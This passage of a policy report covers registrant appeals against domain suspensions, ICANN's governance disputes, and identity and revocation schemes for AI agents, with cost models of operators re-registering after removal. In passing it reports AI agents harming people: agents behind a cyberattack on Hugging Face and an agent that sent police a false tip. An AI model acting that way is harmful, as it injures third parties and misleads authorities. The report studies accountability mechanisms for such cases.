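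The participant blamed the registrar's incentives. A registrar that suspends too much loses a few small customers, while one that responds too little to abuse reports faces compliance costs and damage to its reputation. Since August 2026, registrars have also had the example of Trustname's termination. Suspending everything in a suspicious account is therefore the cheapest way to comply, and a duty to check associated names could make it more common. A complaint form for registrants would be enough for the participant, who did not ask for an elaborate tribunal. The policy could require the form in one sentence.

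Registrars have suggested something more extensive themselves. The undated Registrar Stakeholder Group's *Registrant Protections in DNS Abuse Mitigation* describes four layers of protection:

- A registrar should act only on reports with verifiable evidence, and should not label a name abusive when a third party has compromised it.
- Customer support should, when possible, tell the registrant what kind of abuse someone reported and let her rebut it or fix the problem.
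- Some registrars may offer an ombud, a reviewer inside the company who had no part in the original decision.
- The registrant can go to court, a consumer agency or another outside authority, which may be slow and expensive.

The first is a good rule for making decisions, but it doesn't help someone who believes the registrar has broken it. The second often sends the complaint back to the team that suspended the name. An ombud would solve that problem, and the paper notes that an ombud's decisions can bind the registrar, but it leaves this layer optional. It also warns that appeals in general need not bind the registrar. If the registry suspended the name, the registrar should help the customer appeal to the registry.

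In practice, a registrar may offer very little to customers who want to appeal. Unstoppable Domains' *How to Report Domain Abuse* gives people who report abuse a dedicated web form and a target response time of 24 to 48 hours, but for appeals it gives only the address of the general support desk. This meets the participant's minimum request, which was for somewhere to write.

In May 2025 the NetBeacon Institute proposed that ICANN develop a policy on registrant recourse, so that registrants could challenge suspensions made in error by a registrar or registry. This was one of five narrow topics in a white paper. According to the GAC briefing, the GNSO's council has approved two policy processes, one on associated domain checks and one on limits on bulk registration. Governments list subdomain abuse and coordination against botnets among their later priorities. Registrant recourse, the only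 one of the five proposals designed to protect registrants from enforcement, is in neither group.

ICANN may therefore require registrars to investigate more names before it requires them to hear appeals. Adding the right of appeal to the new policy would be simpler than waiting for another policy, because the same process will produce both the investigations and the mistakes.

### What European law requires of platforms

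The European Union has gone further for users of hosting services and online platforms. Under its Digital Services Act, a host that removes a user's content or suspends her account generally has to give her a statement of reasons by the time the restriction takes effect. The statement must give the facts, the law or contract term she allegedly broke, any use of automated tools and the ways to challenge the decision. The host does not have to provide one for deceptive commercial content posted in high volumes, so spammers cannot force its staff to write thousands of explanations.

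An online platform must also accept complaints about a decision, free of charge, for at least six months after it is made. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and software alone may not decide them. The user can then choose an outside dispute body certified by a national regulator. The body charges her nothing or a nominal fee, and normally has 90 days to decide. If she wins, the platform must refund her reasonable expenses. The body's decision does not bind the platform, but she can still go to court.

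The Act also has a version of the trusted notifier. As Kwan notes, national regulators designate "trusted flaggers", whose reports platforms must prioritize. A flagger must show expertise and independence from the platforms and regularly publish reports on its notices. The regulator can suspend or withdraw the status if the flagger sends too many inaccurate notices. Nobody has announced a similar outside check on Meta's status at Newfold.

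Most of this would not help the customer with the 73 names, even in Europe. The Act treats registries and registrars that only manage names as carriers of data, and its rules on giving reasons, handling complaints and outside review apply to hosts or platforms. Small companies are exempt from many of the platform rules. A registrar has lighter duties, such as explaining its restrictions in its terms and applying them diligently, objectively and proportionately. Oddly, a user who loses one post on a large platform has a clearer right to an explanation than a company that loses its website and all its email.

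### What an overturn rate can show

Few figures show how often domain companies reverse a suspension. The registrar NiceNIC (2026) reports that in April 2026 it received 28,176 complaints about 10,314 names, suspended 8,160 of them and later restored 350 of those, or 4.29 per cent.

This figure should not be read as NiceNIC's error rate. Some of the 350 registrants may have cleaned up a hacked site, in which case the pause was justified when NiceNIC imposed it. Others with a good case may never have asked for their names back. One advantage of the figure is that it compares restored names with every name the company paused. Many appeal systems count only the cases that someone appealed, which can make the results very misleading.

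Suppose a registrar suspends 10,000 names and gets 500 wrong. If appealing is easy, perhaps 300 of the wronged registrants appeal, along with 700 fraudsters who have nothing to lose. A reviewer who never makes a mistake restores 300 names, so the overturn rate is 30 per cent. Now suppose the registrar hides the appeal form and demands identity documents, and only 50 wronged registrants and 10 fraudsters appeal. The same reviewer overturns 83 per cent of the appeals, although the original decisions have not changed. The number of wronged registrants who never get their names back rises from 200 to 450.

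| | Easy to appeal | Hard to appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful suspensions | 500 | 500 |
| Appeals by wronged registrants | 300 | 50 |
| Appeals by fraudsters | 700 | 10 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 30% | 83% |
| Wronged registrants left without a name | 200 | 450 |

A high overturn rate can therefore result from careless decisions or a difficult appeal process. A low rate can result from accurate decisions, many hopeless appeals, or a reviewer who always sides with colleagues. The cases that reach outside bodies are even less representative, because a company that corrects its obvious mistakes internally leaves only the disputes it was determined to fight.

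To estimate the real error rate, an independent reviewer would have to re-examine a random sample of all suspensions, including those nobody appealed. Identity Digital says experts audit its takedowns every month. It could publish how many of the audited decisions were wrong.

### The least a sanctioned party needs

None of the arrangements described here gives a registrant everything she would need to correct a mistake.

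| Arrangement | Notice | Reasons | Who reviews it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police request to Nominet | Normally 48 hours in advance | The accusing agency's contact details | The accusing agency |
| US seizure of Dajaz1 | None in advance | An affidavit, followed by secret filings | A judge who heard only the government |
| The 73 names | With the suspension | A general statement about the account | Nobody |
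| Registrars' own paper | When possible | The type of abuse, when possible | Customer support |
| EU rules for platforms | By the time the restriction starts | Facts, rule broken and use of automation | Qualified staff at the platform |

The first requirement is to notify the registrant, who may otherwise blame a technical fault and lose days looking for it. When the registrar has good evidence that a name was registered maliciously, it can suspend the name and notify the registrant at the same time. Advance notice can help an abuser, as Trustname's warning to a malware distributor did.

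Reasons and evidence are separate requirements. "Your account poses a high risk" is a reason of sorts, but the customer cannot refute it without knowing which domain names and what conduct the registrar means. If the registrar had sent him a list of the names, with a screenshot or web address for each, he could have pointed out that four were not his. A registrar may need to withhold a victim's identity or the details of a detection method, but it can usually do so and still show what it thinks happened.

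Neither the person who made the decision nor the accuser should review it. The agencies in Nominet's procedure are public bodies, and a court may eventually hear the case, but the procedure still breaks this rule by having the accuser conduct the first review. A small registrar cannot be expected to employ a full-time ombud, but several could share one. The reviewer also needs the power to restore the name, because an opinion that the registrar may ignore does little to help a business that is offline.

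How quickly all this has to happen depends on the harm on both sides. Let *p* be the probability that the accusation is true, *H* the harm that an abusive name would do during a notice period, and *C* the cost to an innocent registrant of a suspension without notice. Suspending first is the better choice when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

If a registrar is 95 per cent sure that a page is stealing passwords, it should suspend first unless the loss to an innocent registrant would be more than 19 times the harm from a real phishing page. This rule nearly always favours suspending a new name with no other content, but would nearly always rule out suspending Mooo.com first, because the loss included that of about 84,000 websites. Nominet's 48 hours of notice makes sense for a counterfeit shop, where two days' delay adds little harm, but would be useless against a phishing page that is gone within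 a day.

*C* also grows the longer a wrongful suspension lasts, so a registrar that can correct its mistakes within hours can justifiably act on weaker evidence than one that takes weeks. The faster a registrar acts without hearing the registrant, the sooner it should have to hear her afterwards. An emergency suspension could expire after a few days unless a reviewer renewed it after considering the registrant's answer. Under such a rule, before the end of 2010 the government would have had to either produce its evidence against Dajaz1 or return the name.

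Appeals would cost registrars money, and fraudsters would file some of them. NiceNIC alone paused 8,160 names in one month. But it could handle most appeals in groups, because one customer often holds many names. The customer with the 73 names, for example, would have needed only one review. NiceNIC could also quickly close an appeal if the registrant did not address the evidence.

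## Who controls ICANN and how its power is checked

ICANN could use its policies or contracts to require registrars to let customers appeal a suspension. Registries and registrars have a large say in whether it does, much larger than that of the people who lose domain names, even though ICANN is supposed to make its rules with everyone they affect.

### Making a rule and blocking one

ICANN can impose a new duty on registries and registrars by adopting a consensus policy, which their contracts already require them to follow, or by amending those contracts.

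A consensus policy on generic names starts in the GNSO, whose council launches the work and votes on the result. The council has two houses, one for registries and registrars and the other for business users, trademark owners, internet service providers and non-commercial groups. A policy that creates new duties for registries or registrars needs a majority in each house and a larger majority in at least one, so either house can block it.

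The Board then decides whether to adopt the policy. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) require the Board to give at least 21 days' notice of any policy that would substantially affect other people, let them comment, and publish its reasons and each director's vote. Of the sixteen voting directors, the GNSO chooses two, the community of ordinary internet users chooses one, and a nominating committee drawn from across ICANN chooses eight.

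Governments advise the Board through the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), which has more than 150 members. The Board may reject their advice, but rejecting consensus advice requires a vote of 60 per cent of the Board. The At-Large Advisory Committee, which represents ordinary users, also has only an advisory role on policy.

ICANN introduced the 2024 duties on DNS abuse by amending its contracts with registries and registrars, which could have voted the amendments down. When ICANN announced the result, it explained that a "no" vote would have sent the amendments back to the negotiators. Only the registries, the registrars and the Board had a vote. Even fewer people take part when ICANN renews its contract with a single registry.

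| Decision | Who has to agree | Who can only advise or comment |
|---|---|---|
| New consensus policy | Both houses of the GNSO council and the Board | Governments, At-Large, the public |
| Amendment to all registrars' contracts | The registrars and the Board | Everyone else |
| Renewal of one registry's contract | ICANN and that registry | Everyone else |
| Change to ICANN's mission | The Board and five community groups acting jointly | The public |

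### The root zone, the fees and the ban on regulating content

ICANN's power comes from the root zone, the internet's master list of top-level domains. A computer looking for example.org uses it to find the servers that handle .org. ICANN decides which top-level domains go on the list and who runs each generic one, and those operators must sign a contract with ICANN. A company could set up a top-level domain without ICANN, but hardly anyone's computer would find it. No law gives ICANN this power, and its bylaws disclaim any "governmentally authorized regulatory authority". An AI agent, by contrast, can use the web without being on a comparable list.

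Registries and registrars also provide most of ICANN's income, through fees that depend largely on how many names they register. ICANN therefore earns more when the industry sells more names, including names sold to fraudsters. But ICANN loses little income when it terminates a single registrar such as Trustname, because the names move to another registrar that pays the same kind of fee. The fees also mean that ICANN does not have to ask governments for money.

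A bylaw that ICANN adopted in May 2016 limits how it can use its leverage. ICANN "shall not regulate" services that use domain names, or the content of those services, outside its technical mission (ICANN, 2016). It may still negotiate and enforce contracts that serve its mission, and nobody can use the ban to challenge registry and registrar contracts that were in force on 1 October 2016, or later ones with substantially the same terms.

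The ban binds only ICANN, so Donuts was free to suspend pirate sites for Hollywood under its own rules. The Board later considered letting ICANN enforce registries' voluntary promises about website content, but saw "political, practical, and reputational risks" and believed it would first have to amend the bylaws. *Jury still out on ICANN's content policing powers* explains that the Board could not have amended them without the consent of the Empowered Community, a body of five groups within ICANN.

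### Ways to challenge a decision

From 1998, ICANN worked under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, which gave up its oversight in 2016. The Empowered Community took over part of this oversight. Its members are the GNSO, the equivalent bodies for country-code domains and internet addresses, the At-Large committee and the GAC. Acting together, they can remove directors, recall the whole Board or take ICANN to independent review.

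The bylaws also limit governments' ability to protect their own advice. If GAC advice was a material factor in a Board decision, the GAC cannot vote on whether to challenge that decision. A challenge that would normally need four supporting groups then needs only three, provided no more than one group objects.

A company or person harmed by one of ICANN's decisions normally has 30 days to ask the Board to reconsider it. They must show that ICANN broke its own rules, ignored important information or relied on false information. A committee of directors examines the request, usually after hearing from ICANN's ombudsman, and the Board must decide within 135 days. This process can correct staff mistakes, but it is a poor check on the Board because the Board makes the final decision on complaints about itself.

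The Independent Review Process takes the dispute outside ICANN. The claimant and ICANN each choose a panelist, and those two choose a third. The panel decides whether ICANN violated its articles of incorporation or bylaws. It makes its own findings of fact but may not replace the Board's reasonable business judgment with its own. ICANN pays the administrative costs, and each side normally pays its own lawyers. The bylaws make the panel's decision binding and set a target of six months for reaching it.

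Neither procedure helps a registrant whose only complaint is that her registrar suspended her domain name, because both examine only what ICANN did. Because ICANN is a California non-profit, the state's attorney general can also investigate whether it is keeping to its stated purposes and can take it to court.

### The fight over .africa

Sophia Bekele founded DotConnectAfrica (DCA) to apply for .africa. According to the California Court of Appeal's *DotConnectAfrica Trust v. Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2021), the African Union Commission endorsed her plan in August 2009 but withdrew its support the following April and invited proposals. DCA boycotted the selection, claiming the Commission had already decided the outcome. ZA Central Registry, a South African non-profit, was the only applicant and won the Commission's backing. Both organisations applied to ICANN in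 2012. ICANN required applicants to have support from 60 per cent of the region's governments.

In April 2013 the GAC advised ICANN by consensus to stop DCA's application, without giving a reason. A committee of ICANN's Board followed the advice in June and in August declined to reconsider its decision. DCA filed for independent review in October.

ICANN signed a contract with ZA in March 2014, while the review was pending. It had told DCA that the grounds for the case were "exceedingly weak". In May the panel ordered ICANN to stop processing .africa. The panel also criticised ICANN for making no visible progress on the standing panel that its bylaws required, which could have heard such urgent requests.

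ICANN argued that the panel's decisions were only advisory. The panel rejected this, partly because every applicant had to waive the right to sue ICANN. If ICANN could also ignore the panel's decisions, an applicant who won would have no remedy.

The International Centre for Dispute Resolution's *Final Declaration* (2015) records testimony by Heather Dryden, a former GAC chair, confirming that the governments had not agreed on a rationale for their objection. Asked about the African Union Commission's unclear status in the committee, she replied: "We leave things unclear so we don't have conflict." The three panelists unanimously found that the Board had violated ICANN's articles and bylaws. DCA had received no notice and no chance to defend itself before the governments decided, and the Board should at least have investigated before rejecting the application.

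The panel recommended that ICANN keep .africa on hold and resume evaluating DCA. It also made ICANN pay the full cost of the review, about $408,000, including $198,046 to reimburse DCA. It did not decide that DCA should get .africa, and it made no finding on DCA's accusations of favouritism.

The Board accepted the decision a week later. NCUC (2015), a group of non-commercial users within ICANN, thought the Board had little choice, given the growing pressure for more accountability. But ZA apparently had the support of all 55 African states by then, and DCA refused to supply new letters of support. ICANN rejected DCA again and awarded .africa to ZA.

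DCA sued in 2016. Murphy reports that a judge ruled that the waiver covered five of its 11 claims but let the other six, which related to alleged fraud, go ahead. The trial court later blocked those six as well, because DCA had won procedural advantages in the review by insisting that it could not sue. The appeal court upheld that decision in 2021.

In CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, Bekele alleges staff misconduct and "panel corruption" and argues that ICANN's model can hide capture. She led the losing applicant. Neither the review panel nor the appeal court made such findings, and no court tried the fraud claims, so her allegations remain untested. Murphy does report that ICANN drafted a letter of government support on the African Union's behalf. ICANN told the panel that it had done nothing wrong in cooperating with the Commission and would have given the same help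 if the Commission had backed DCA.

The panel's findings show that governments could stop an applicant without explaining themselves and that the Board let them. This is a serious fault in the procedure, but weak evidence that governments controlled the result. African states had an obvious interest in .africa, ICANN had announced the 60 per cent rule in advance, and DCA would probably have failed even with fair treatment from the start.

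### Price caps on .org

In June 2019 ICANN renewed the registry contracts for .org and .info and removed the caps on wholesale prices. BTW Media reports that the old .org contract had capped the price at $8.25 in 2013 and let the cap rise by up to 10 per cent a year from 2014. ICANN received more than 3,200 comments on the .org renewal, overwhelmingly against lifting the caps. Its consultations rarely attract more than 50 comments, according to The Register (2019). Staff published a summary of the comments and signed the contracts 27 days later.

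Namecheap, a registrar that buys .org names at the wholesale price, asked the Board to reconsider. The Board refused. Namecheap then went to independent review and won in December 2022. The panel found that removing the price caps was a policy decision, which the Board should have made formally and with public reasons. Instead, staff had gone ahead with the Board's informal support. But the panel did not rule that the caps had to stay, and it had no power to rewrite a contract.

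In November 2024, after commissioning an economic report, the Board of ICANN (2024) formally decided to leave both contracts without price controls. A California court confirmed the panel's findings in 2025. Namecheap then asked the court to make ICANN approach the registries about new caps, but the court refused (Murphy, 2026). By then Namecheap (2024) had started a second review, arguing that ICANN had failed to remedy the breaches. *Namecheap abandons fight for .org price caps* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Namecheap dropped that case in November 2025.

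Bekele cites Namecheap among the claimants who won and got nothing, and the facts largely support her. The Board took the vote it should have taken five years earlier and reached the same result. But if a panel could restore the price caps, three arbitrators would be setting prices for millions of names, which nobody had authorized them to do.

### The sale of .org

Public Interest Registry, which runs .org, belongs to the Internet Society, a non-profit. In November 2019, less than five months after the price caps ended, the society announced that it would sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. The registry would become a for-profit company with $360 million of debt. The Internet Society would gain an endowment to replace the registry's annual contributions, which exceeded $48 million in 2018.

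ICANN was not a party to the sale, but its contract with the registry required ICANN's approval, which it could not unreasonably withhold. The Internet Commerce Association, which represents domain investors, sent the first letter of concern two days after the announcement. The At-Large committee and a coalition of 824 non-profits also objected.

The registry offered to limit its prices until June 2027 and to create a Stewardship Council that could veto changes to the registry's policies on censorship and the use of registrants' data. In ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020), the Board objected that the registry's directors would approve the council's members, so the council could become "captured by or beholden to" the new owners. ICANN would also have had to enforce the registry's promises, which the Board did not want to do.

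Xavier Becerra, then California's attorney general, had been investigating since January. According to CircleID's *The .ORG Acquisition Delayed Following California's Attorney General Letter to ICANN* (2020), his letter reached ICANN on 15 April 2020, hours before the Board planned to decide. Becerra (2020), in *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement*, urged ICANN to reject the sale because Ethos had no track record and the debt could endanger the registry. He cited the price-cap comments as a sign of "mounting concern" that ICANN was no longer responsive to its stakeholders, and promised to take "whatever action necessary" to protect the non-profit community.

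The Board postponed its decision, then refused consent on 30 April. It gave reasons of its own, including the debt, the loss of non-profit status and the lack of information about some investors. It said the letter was one factor but not decisive by itself. This may be true, since the Board had been questioning the registry for months, but nobody outside the Board knows how it would have voted without the letter.

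After ICANN rejected the .org buyout, the Internet Society complained that it had "acted as a regulatory body it was never meant to be" (Digital Watch, *The .org controversy*). Ethos called the refusal a "dangerous precedent" (Murphy, *"Dangerous precedent" as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*, 2020). The Board did judge whether a company would make a suitable owner, which is closer to regulation than to technical coordination. But the contract allowed the Board to consider the public interest, and the ban on regulating content does not cover who owns a registry.

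California's intervention probably helped .org registrants, but it is an odd safeguard for them to rely on because most of the world's registrants cannot vote for California's attorney general. A less careful attorney general could use the same powers to push ICANN towards a decision that suited only the state.

### Has anyone captured ICANN?

A body is captured when the interests it is supposed to govern, or a single faction, gain control of it. The usual explanation is that a few companies have a lot at stake while everyone else has a little. For example, there were about 10.5 million .org names in 2020, so a one-dollar increase in the wholesale price would have earned the registry about $10.5 million more a year and cost the holder of one name a dollar. With that much at stake, a registry can afford to send staff to every ICANN meeting, while hardly any registrant would read the agenda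 to save a dollar.

ICANN's decision to lift the price caps is the best evidence of capture by industry. Kevin Ohashi of Review Signal found that 98 per cent of the comments opposed the change, according to Domain Name Wire. Most of the few supporters he could trace had conflicts of interest, such as lobbying for a registry or belonging to an Internet Society chapter. Many opponents had interests too, since registrars and domain investors benefit from low wholesale prices. The process counts against ICANN, because staff made the change in private talks with the registries and without the formal vote that its bylaws required.

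The charge against trademark owners is harder to sustain today. They have their own group in the GNSO, the Intellectual Property Interests Constituency, and its active members may receive funding to travel to ICANN meetings. But they share a voting house with groups that often disagree with them, and they did not get counterfeiting or piracy included in the definition of DNS abuse. Their greatest success is still the UDRP. The council's voting rules now help protect it, because registrants who want to change it would need support in both houses.

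ICANN's defenders argue, with good evidence, that its factions restrain one another. A registrar challenged the registries' new contracts, and domain investors and non-profits both opposed the sale of .org. No single faction seems to control ICANN. But factions can restrain each other only when they have a say in the decision, and they had very little in the .org and .info renewals. Mutual vetoes also favour existing rules, including bad ones, and they don't help people whom no faction represents, such as a registrant who hadn't heard of ICANN before she lost her website.

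The At-Large committee is supposed to speak for those people. Esther Dyson, ICANN's founding chair, later supported the committee's work. She writes in *A critical and timely question* that the committee had trouble interesting the public because domain names are "hardly a key element" of most people's business or personal lives. Dyson discloses that she now advises a group applying to run .agent, and she wrongly describes the .org deal as ICANN's attempt to sell the registry. Neither point casts much doubt on her account of At-Large, since most people have little financial reason to follow the governance of a ten-dollar domain name. Charles Mok, who once chaired At-Large's organisation for Asia and the Pacific, is somewhat more positive. Replying to Bekele, he conceded that civil society's participation was "not perfect by any means" but said that ICANN had at least included it from the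 beginning.

More volunteers would not give At-Large a vote on policy. In *Price caps*, a message to the At-Large mailing list, Leibovitch (2019) called for governments, technicians and public interest bodies to make policy and for industry only to advise, reversing their current roles. That would have made it much harder to remove the price caps over the objections of .org's users. But it would also have given more power to the governments that rejected DCA without a hearing, and left registries and registrars with less reason to sign contracts whose terms they could no longer block.

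## Tying an agent to someone who answers for it

ICANN can discipline a registrar because it knows which company signed the contract, and a registrar can suspend a domain name because the registry lists each name only once. An AI agent is harder to identify because its operator can copy it to another server, rename it, rewrite its instructions or connect it to a different model within minutes. If a payment company blocks an agent called ShopHelper, the operator can bring the same program back that afternoon as BuyMate, and the company will have no reason to connect the two.

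It also isn't obvious what should count as the same agent. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), reporting proposals from a workshop held that August, note that agents can split into separate versions, run as identical copies or merge with one another. They want an identity system that works whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Sanctioning one copy would leave all the others unaffected, but sanctions on the underlying model would penalize every honest customer of its developer. In most cases it is more useful to sanction the operator, who can repair the fault, pay compensation or lose access.

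Even without a special system, people can sometimes trace an agent to someone who answers for it. The agents behind a recent cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, eventually turned out to be OpenAI's. Hadfield and her co-authors expect harder cases, in which operators hide their involvement or agents run with no human behind them.

### How the Agent Name Service registers an agent

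The Agent Name Service (ANS) identifies an agent by a domain name and a version number. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) proposed the original scheme, which imitated domain names without using real DNS records. In *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it on actual domain names. They submitted their draft as individuals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft did not have the IETF's endorsement, and it expired on 15 October 2026.

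On 10 November, ANS became a project of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software. Eleven organisations support it, and a steering committee now develops the specification. Its seven documents are still drafts, so the rules may change. GoDaddy, the registrar where Courtney works, already runs a registration service.

Suppose a travel firm wants to register a booking agent at booking.example.com. Under the April draft, registration has five steps:

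1. The company that hosts the agent, which may be the travel firm itself, applies to a registration authority. It supplies the domain name, a version number, at least one address where the agent can be reached and a request for an identity certificate.
2. The authority checks that the host controls the domain. It issues a value that the host must publish in the domain's DNS records or on its website. GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation* describes an automatic check for GoDaddy's own domains.
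3. The authority obtains two certificates for the agent. The server certificate, the kind that secure websites use, covers booking.example.com and survives software updates. The identity certificate covers a single version, named ans://v1.0.0.booking.example.com.
4. The authority enters the registration in a transparency log, a public record that only ever grows, and then delivers the certificates to the host.
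5. The host publishes DNS records that point other agents to the log entry.

The log makes tampering visible. Its operator computes a short fingerprint of every entry, then repeatedly combines the fingerprints in pairs until one remains. Changing an old entry would change that final fingerprint, which outsiders can compare with earlier copies. To prove that an entry is in a log of *n* entries, the operator supplies only about log₂ *n* fingerprints. For a billion entries, that is about 30 fingerprints, or less than a kilobyte.

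A relying service chooses whether to verify the server certificate alone, compare it with a fingerprint in the DNS, or also look up the registration in the log. The draft calls these levels of checking bronze, silver and gold. The labels describe how carefully the relying service checked, but they could easily be mistaken for ratings of the agent's quality.

Every change to the agent's software requires a new version number and a new registration, so the process has to be fast. The draft sets targets of a median activation time under two minutes and 1,000 registrations an hour. That speed would help an expelled operator as much as it helps a developer who fixes bugs daily.

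### Who may ask for a revocation

The host can ask the registration authority to revoke a registration, and signs the request so that the host cannot later deny making it. The authority then revokes the identity certificate, records the revocation in the log and tells the host which DNS records to delete.

The authority must also revoke a registration on its own initiative if control of the domain changes. It may discover the change when a repeated domain check fails, when public registration data shows a new owner, or when a different customer registers an agent at the same address. Suspending a domain could therefore end an agent's registration indirectly. For example, if a registrar suspended example.com for phishing, the booking agent would fail its next domain check.

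Outsiders have a much smaller role. Monitoring services can compare an agent's live records with the log and report any mismatch, but the authority must confirm the mismatch for itself rather than act on one monitor's report. It then publishes a "suppression event", which leads directories to stop listing the agent. Unlike revocation, suppression can be reversed. Under the design document *Agent Name Service*, the authority publishes only a warning and the agent stays active.

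These precautions make it hard for a competitor to disable an agent with false reports. But the monitors look only for incorrect records, and a fraudulent agent can keep its records correct. The design document bars the authority from assessing an agent's behaviour.

GoDaddy's interface gives outsiders no more power. *Revoke an active agent or cancel a pending registration* requires an API key or an access token with permission to change registrations. The caller must also choose one of seven reasons listed in GoDaddy's *Revocation*. They include a compromised key, the end of a service and "privilege withdrawn", but not fraud or abuse. GoDaddy then adds the certificate to a revocation list and flags the agent's entry in the registry, but this affects only services that check the list or the registry.

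So even if Anthropic had registered the agent that sent the false tip in Philadelphia, the police could not have used this interface to get it revoked. They could have complained to GoDaddy by other means, but the draft neither requires a registration authority to investigate nor gives it a standard for deciding. Courtney and colleagues list "dispute arbitration" among the subjects of a future paper on governance.

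Revocation also applies to a version of an agent, not to its operator. The draft describes how a developer can withdraw a faulty version and register a replacement, and it doesn't stop an operator from doing the same after a revocation for misconduct. To keep an operator out, an authority would need a rule that covers the operator or at least the domain.

### What a valid registration leaves open

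ANS would still have helped the Philadelphia police. If the agent had been registered and had presented its certificate, the certificate would have led them to a domain name, and probably to Anthropic, on the day they read the tip, instead of leaving them to wait 81 days for the company to tell them.

The link to a domain is weaker when the operator is dishonest. In the draft's example, a company's payment agent has to send $50,000 to a supplier. An attacker registers a domain that resembles the supplier's and passes the domain check because he does control that domain. To learn which organisation is behind it, the payment agent needs stronger evidence, such as a certificate whose issuer has checked the organisation's identity. Operators can also supply a Legal Entity Identifier, an international code for companies, but ANS requires neither. A name under the proposed .agent domain would have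 the same weakness unless its registry checked who was applying.

If the supplier's agent runs on a shared platform, at an address such as supplier.platform.example, the domain check identifies the platform rather than the supplier. The supplier can sign a statement authorising the platform to act for it, but that is optional too.

ANS does not prove that an agent still runs the code that someone checked. The version number is a label that the host chooses. A supplier could pass a security audit and replace its model the next day without changing the label, and the certificates would remain valid. According to the design document, an operator should register again after changing the model, its instructions or its tools, but the protocol cannot enforce this. Courtney and colleagues hope that secure hardware will eventually be able to attest to which program is running.

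Even perfect proof of which code an agent runs would not show that the agent behaves well. For example, the model behind the false tip was the one Anthropic meant to run. ANS leaves judgments about conduct to auditors and scoring services, and Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* states, "Applications still decide what a peer may do."

### Ownership records, tokens and licence plates

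Identity Digital, the registry that uses the film industry as a trusted notifier, launched a rival called DNSid in April 2026. Identity Digital (2026) argues that agents receive new credentials whenever they move between platforms, and that existing systems cannot clearly show who is accountable for them. DNSid combines the domain name system, certificates and a blockchain to give each agent a lasting identifier and a record of its owner. If someone has verified the owner's name, it would be more useful to a victim than a domain name. As a registry, Identity Digital has a commercial interest in persuading people that agents need domain names.

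ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, went live in January 2026 and works without a registration authority. An operator creates a token in an identity registry, and the token points to a file with the agent's addresses. A reputation registry holds feedback from people and agents that have dealt with the agent, and a validation registry holds the results of outside checks on its work. According to *Agent Name Service*, this history is permanent even if the token changes owners, which makes the history harder to get rid of than a domain name.

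That is true only for operators who want to keep their history. An operator with terrible feedback can abandon the token and pay a transaction fee for a new one. A fraudster could also buy a token with years of good feedback. Anyone could see the transfer on the blockchain, but the old ratings would be for the previous owner's conduct.

The August workshop modelled its approach on licence plates. Hadfield and colleagues propose that an operator register with a third party and receive a pseudonymous identifier for its agent. The identifier would reveal little by itself, but the registry could trace it to a legally responsible person or company. A service dealing with the agent could ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists, or ask for parts of the agent's profile, such as its model and what its operator has authorised it to do. A neutral party would hold the most sensitive data and release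 it through a legal process if the agent caused harm.

This approach comes closest to what a sanctioning body needs, because it starts with a legal person. It could begin without new legislation, using existing technical standards and voluntary adoption by industry. But it depends most on the registry, which would have to verify identities, resist improper requests and keep the data secure. Criminals can also supply stolen identities or set up a company with no assets.

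| Scheme | What a successful check establishes | How a removed operator could start again |
|---|---|---|
| ANS | Control of a domain and the declared version | Register another version, subdomain or domain |
| DNSid | The recorded owner | Register under another owner's name, if the checks are weak |
| ERC-8004 | Control of a token and its recorded history | Create or buy another token |
| Pseudonymous identifier | A legal person on file at the registry | Use a new company or a stolen identity |

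### The profit from starting again

Suppose an abusive agent earns its operator $200 a day, someone removes it after two days, and a new identity costs $10. Each identity brings in $400 and leaves a profit of $390. If the operator replaces the agent immediately, 15 identities in a month yield $5,850. More generally, with earnings of *r* a day, removal after *T* days and an identity cost of *c*, the profit per identity is

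*rT* − *c*.

The $10 is roughly the price of a domain name, but the actual cost may be lower because ANS accepts subdomains, which a domain holder can create for free. A relying service could respond by blocking the whole domain, but on a shared platform this would also block other customers' agents.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies the same problem in online communities such as auction sites and support groups. In its model, players meet at random and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators receive 1 each. A cheat who meets a cooperator receives 2 and leaves the victim with −1, and two cheats receive 0 each. Everyone can see the history attached to a name. If names are permanent, players can punish individual cheats and trust everyone else, which keeps everyone honest. But if new names are free, a player can cheat and return in the next round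 as a stranger whom everybody trusts.

The players could threaten to stop cooperating after a single offence. In theory this also keeps everyone honest, but one malicious player or one accidental keystroke would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that once such players or mistakes exist, no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation than one in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment at first. With the model's payoffs, a player gains 1 by cheating once. If she comes back as a newcomer and is exploited, she receives −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. Dues will therefore deter her if the chance of facing them in the next round is greater than one half.

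Honest newcomers face the same burden as returning cheats because nobody can tell them apart. A body that sanctions agents can choose what form that burden takes, but it cannot remove it entirely while new identities are easy to get.

The table applies several possible measures to the $390 example. It assumes that:

- an operator forfeits a $400 bond if its agent is removed for abuse, and otherwise gets it back after a year, having borrowed the money at 10 per cent;
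- one newcomer in 20 is abusive and causes $400 of insured losses, so an insurer that cannot tell them apart charges everyone $20;
- under slower trust, a new agent can earn at most $4 a day for its first 30 days, when an honest one would otherwise earn $50.

| Measure | Abuser's profit per identity | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| None | $390 | $10 |
| Removal after one day | $190 | $10 and more risk of wrongful removal |
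| Removal after one hour | −$1.67 | $10 and a still greater risk |
| $400 bond | −$10 | $50 |
| Compulsory insurance | $370 | $30 |
| Slower trust | −$2 if it cheats at once | $1,390 |

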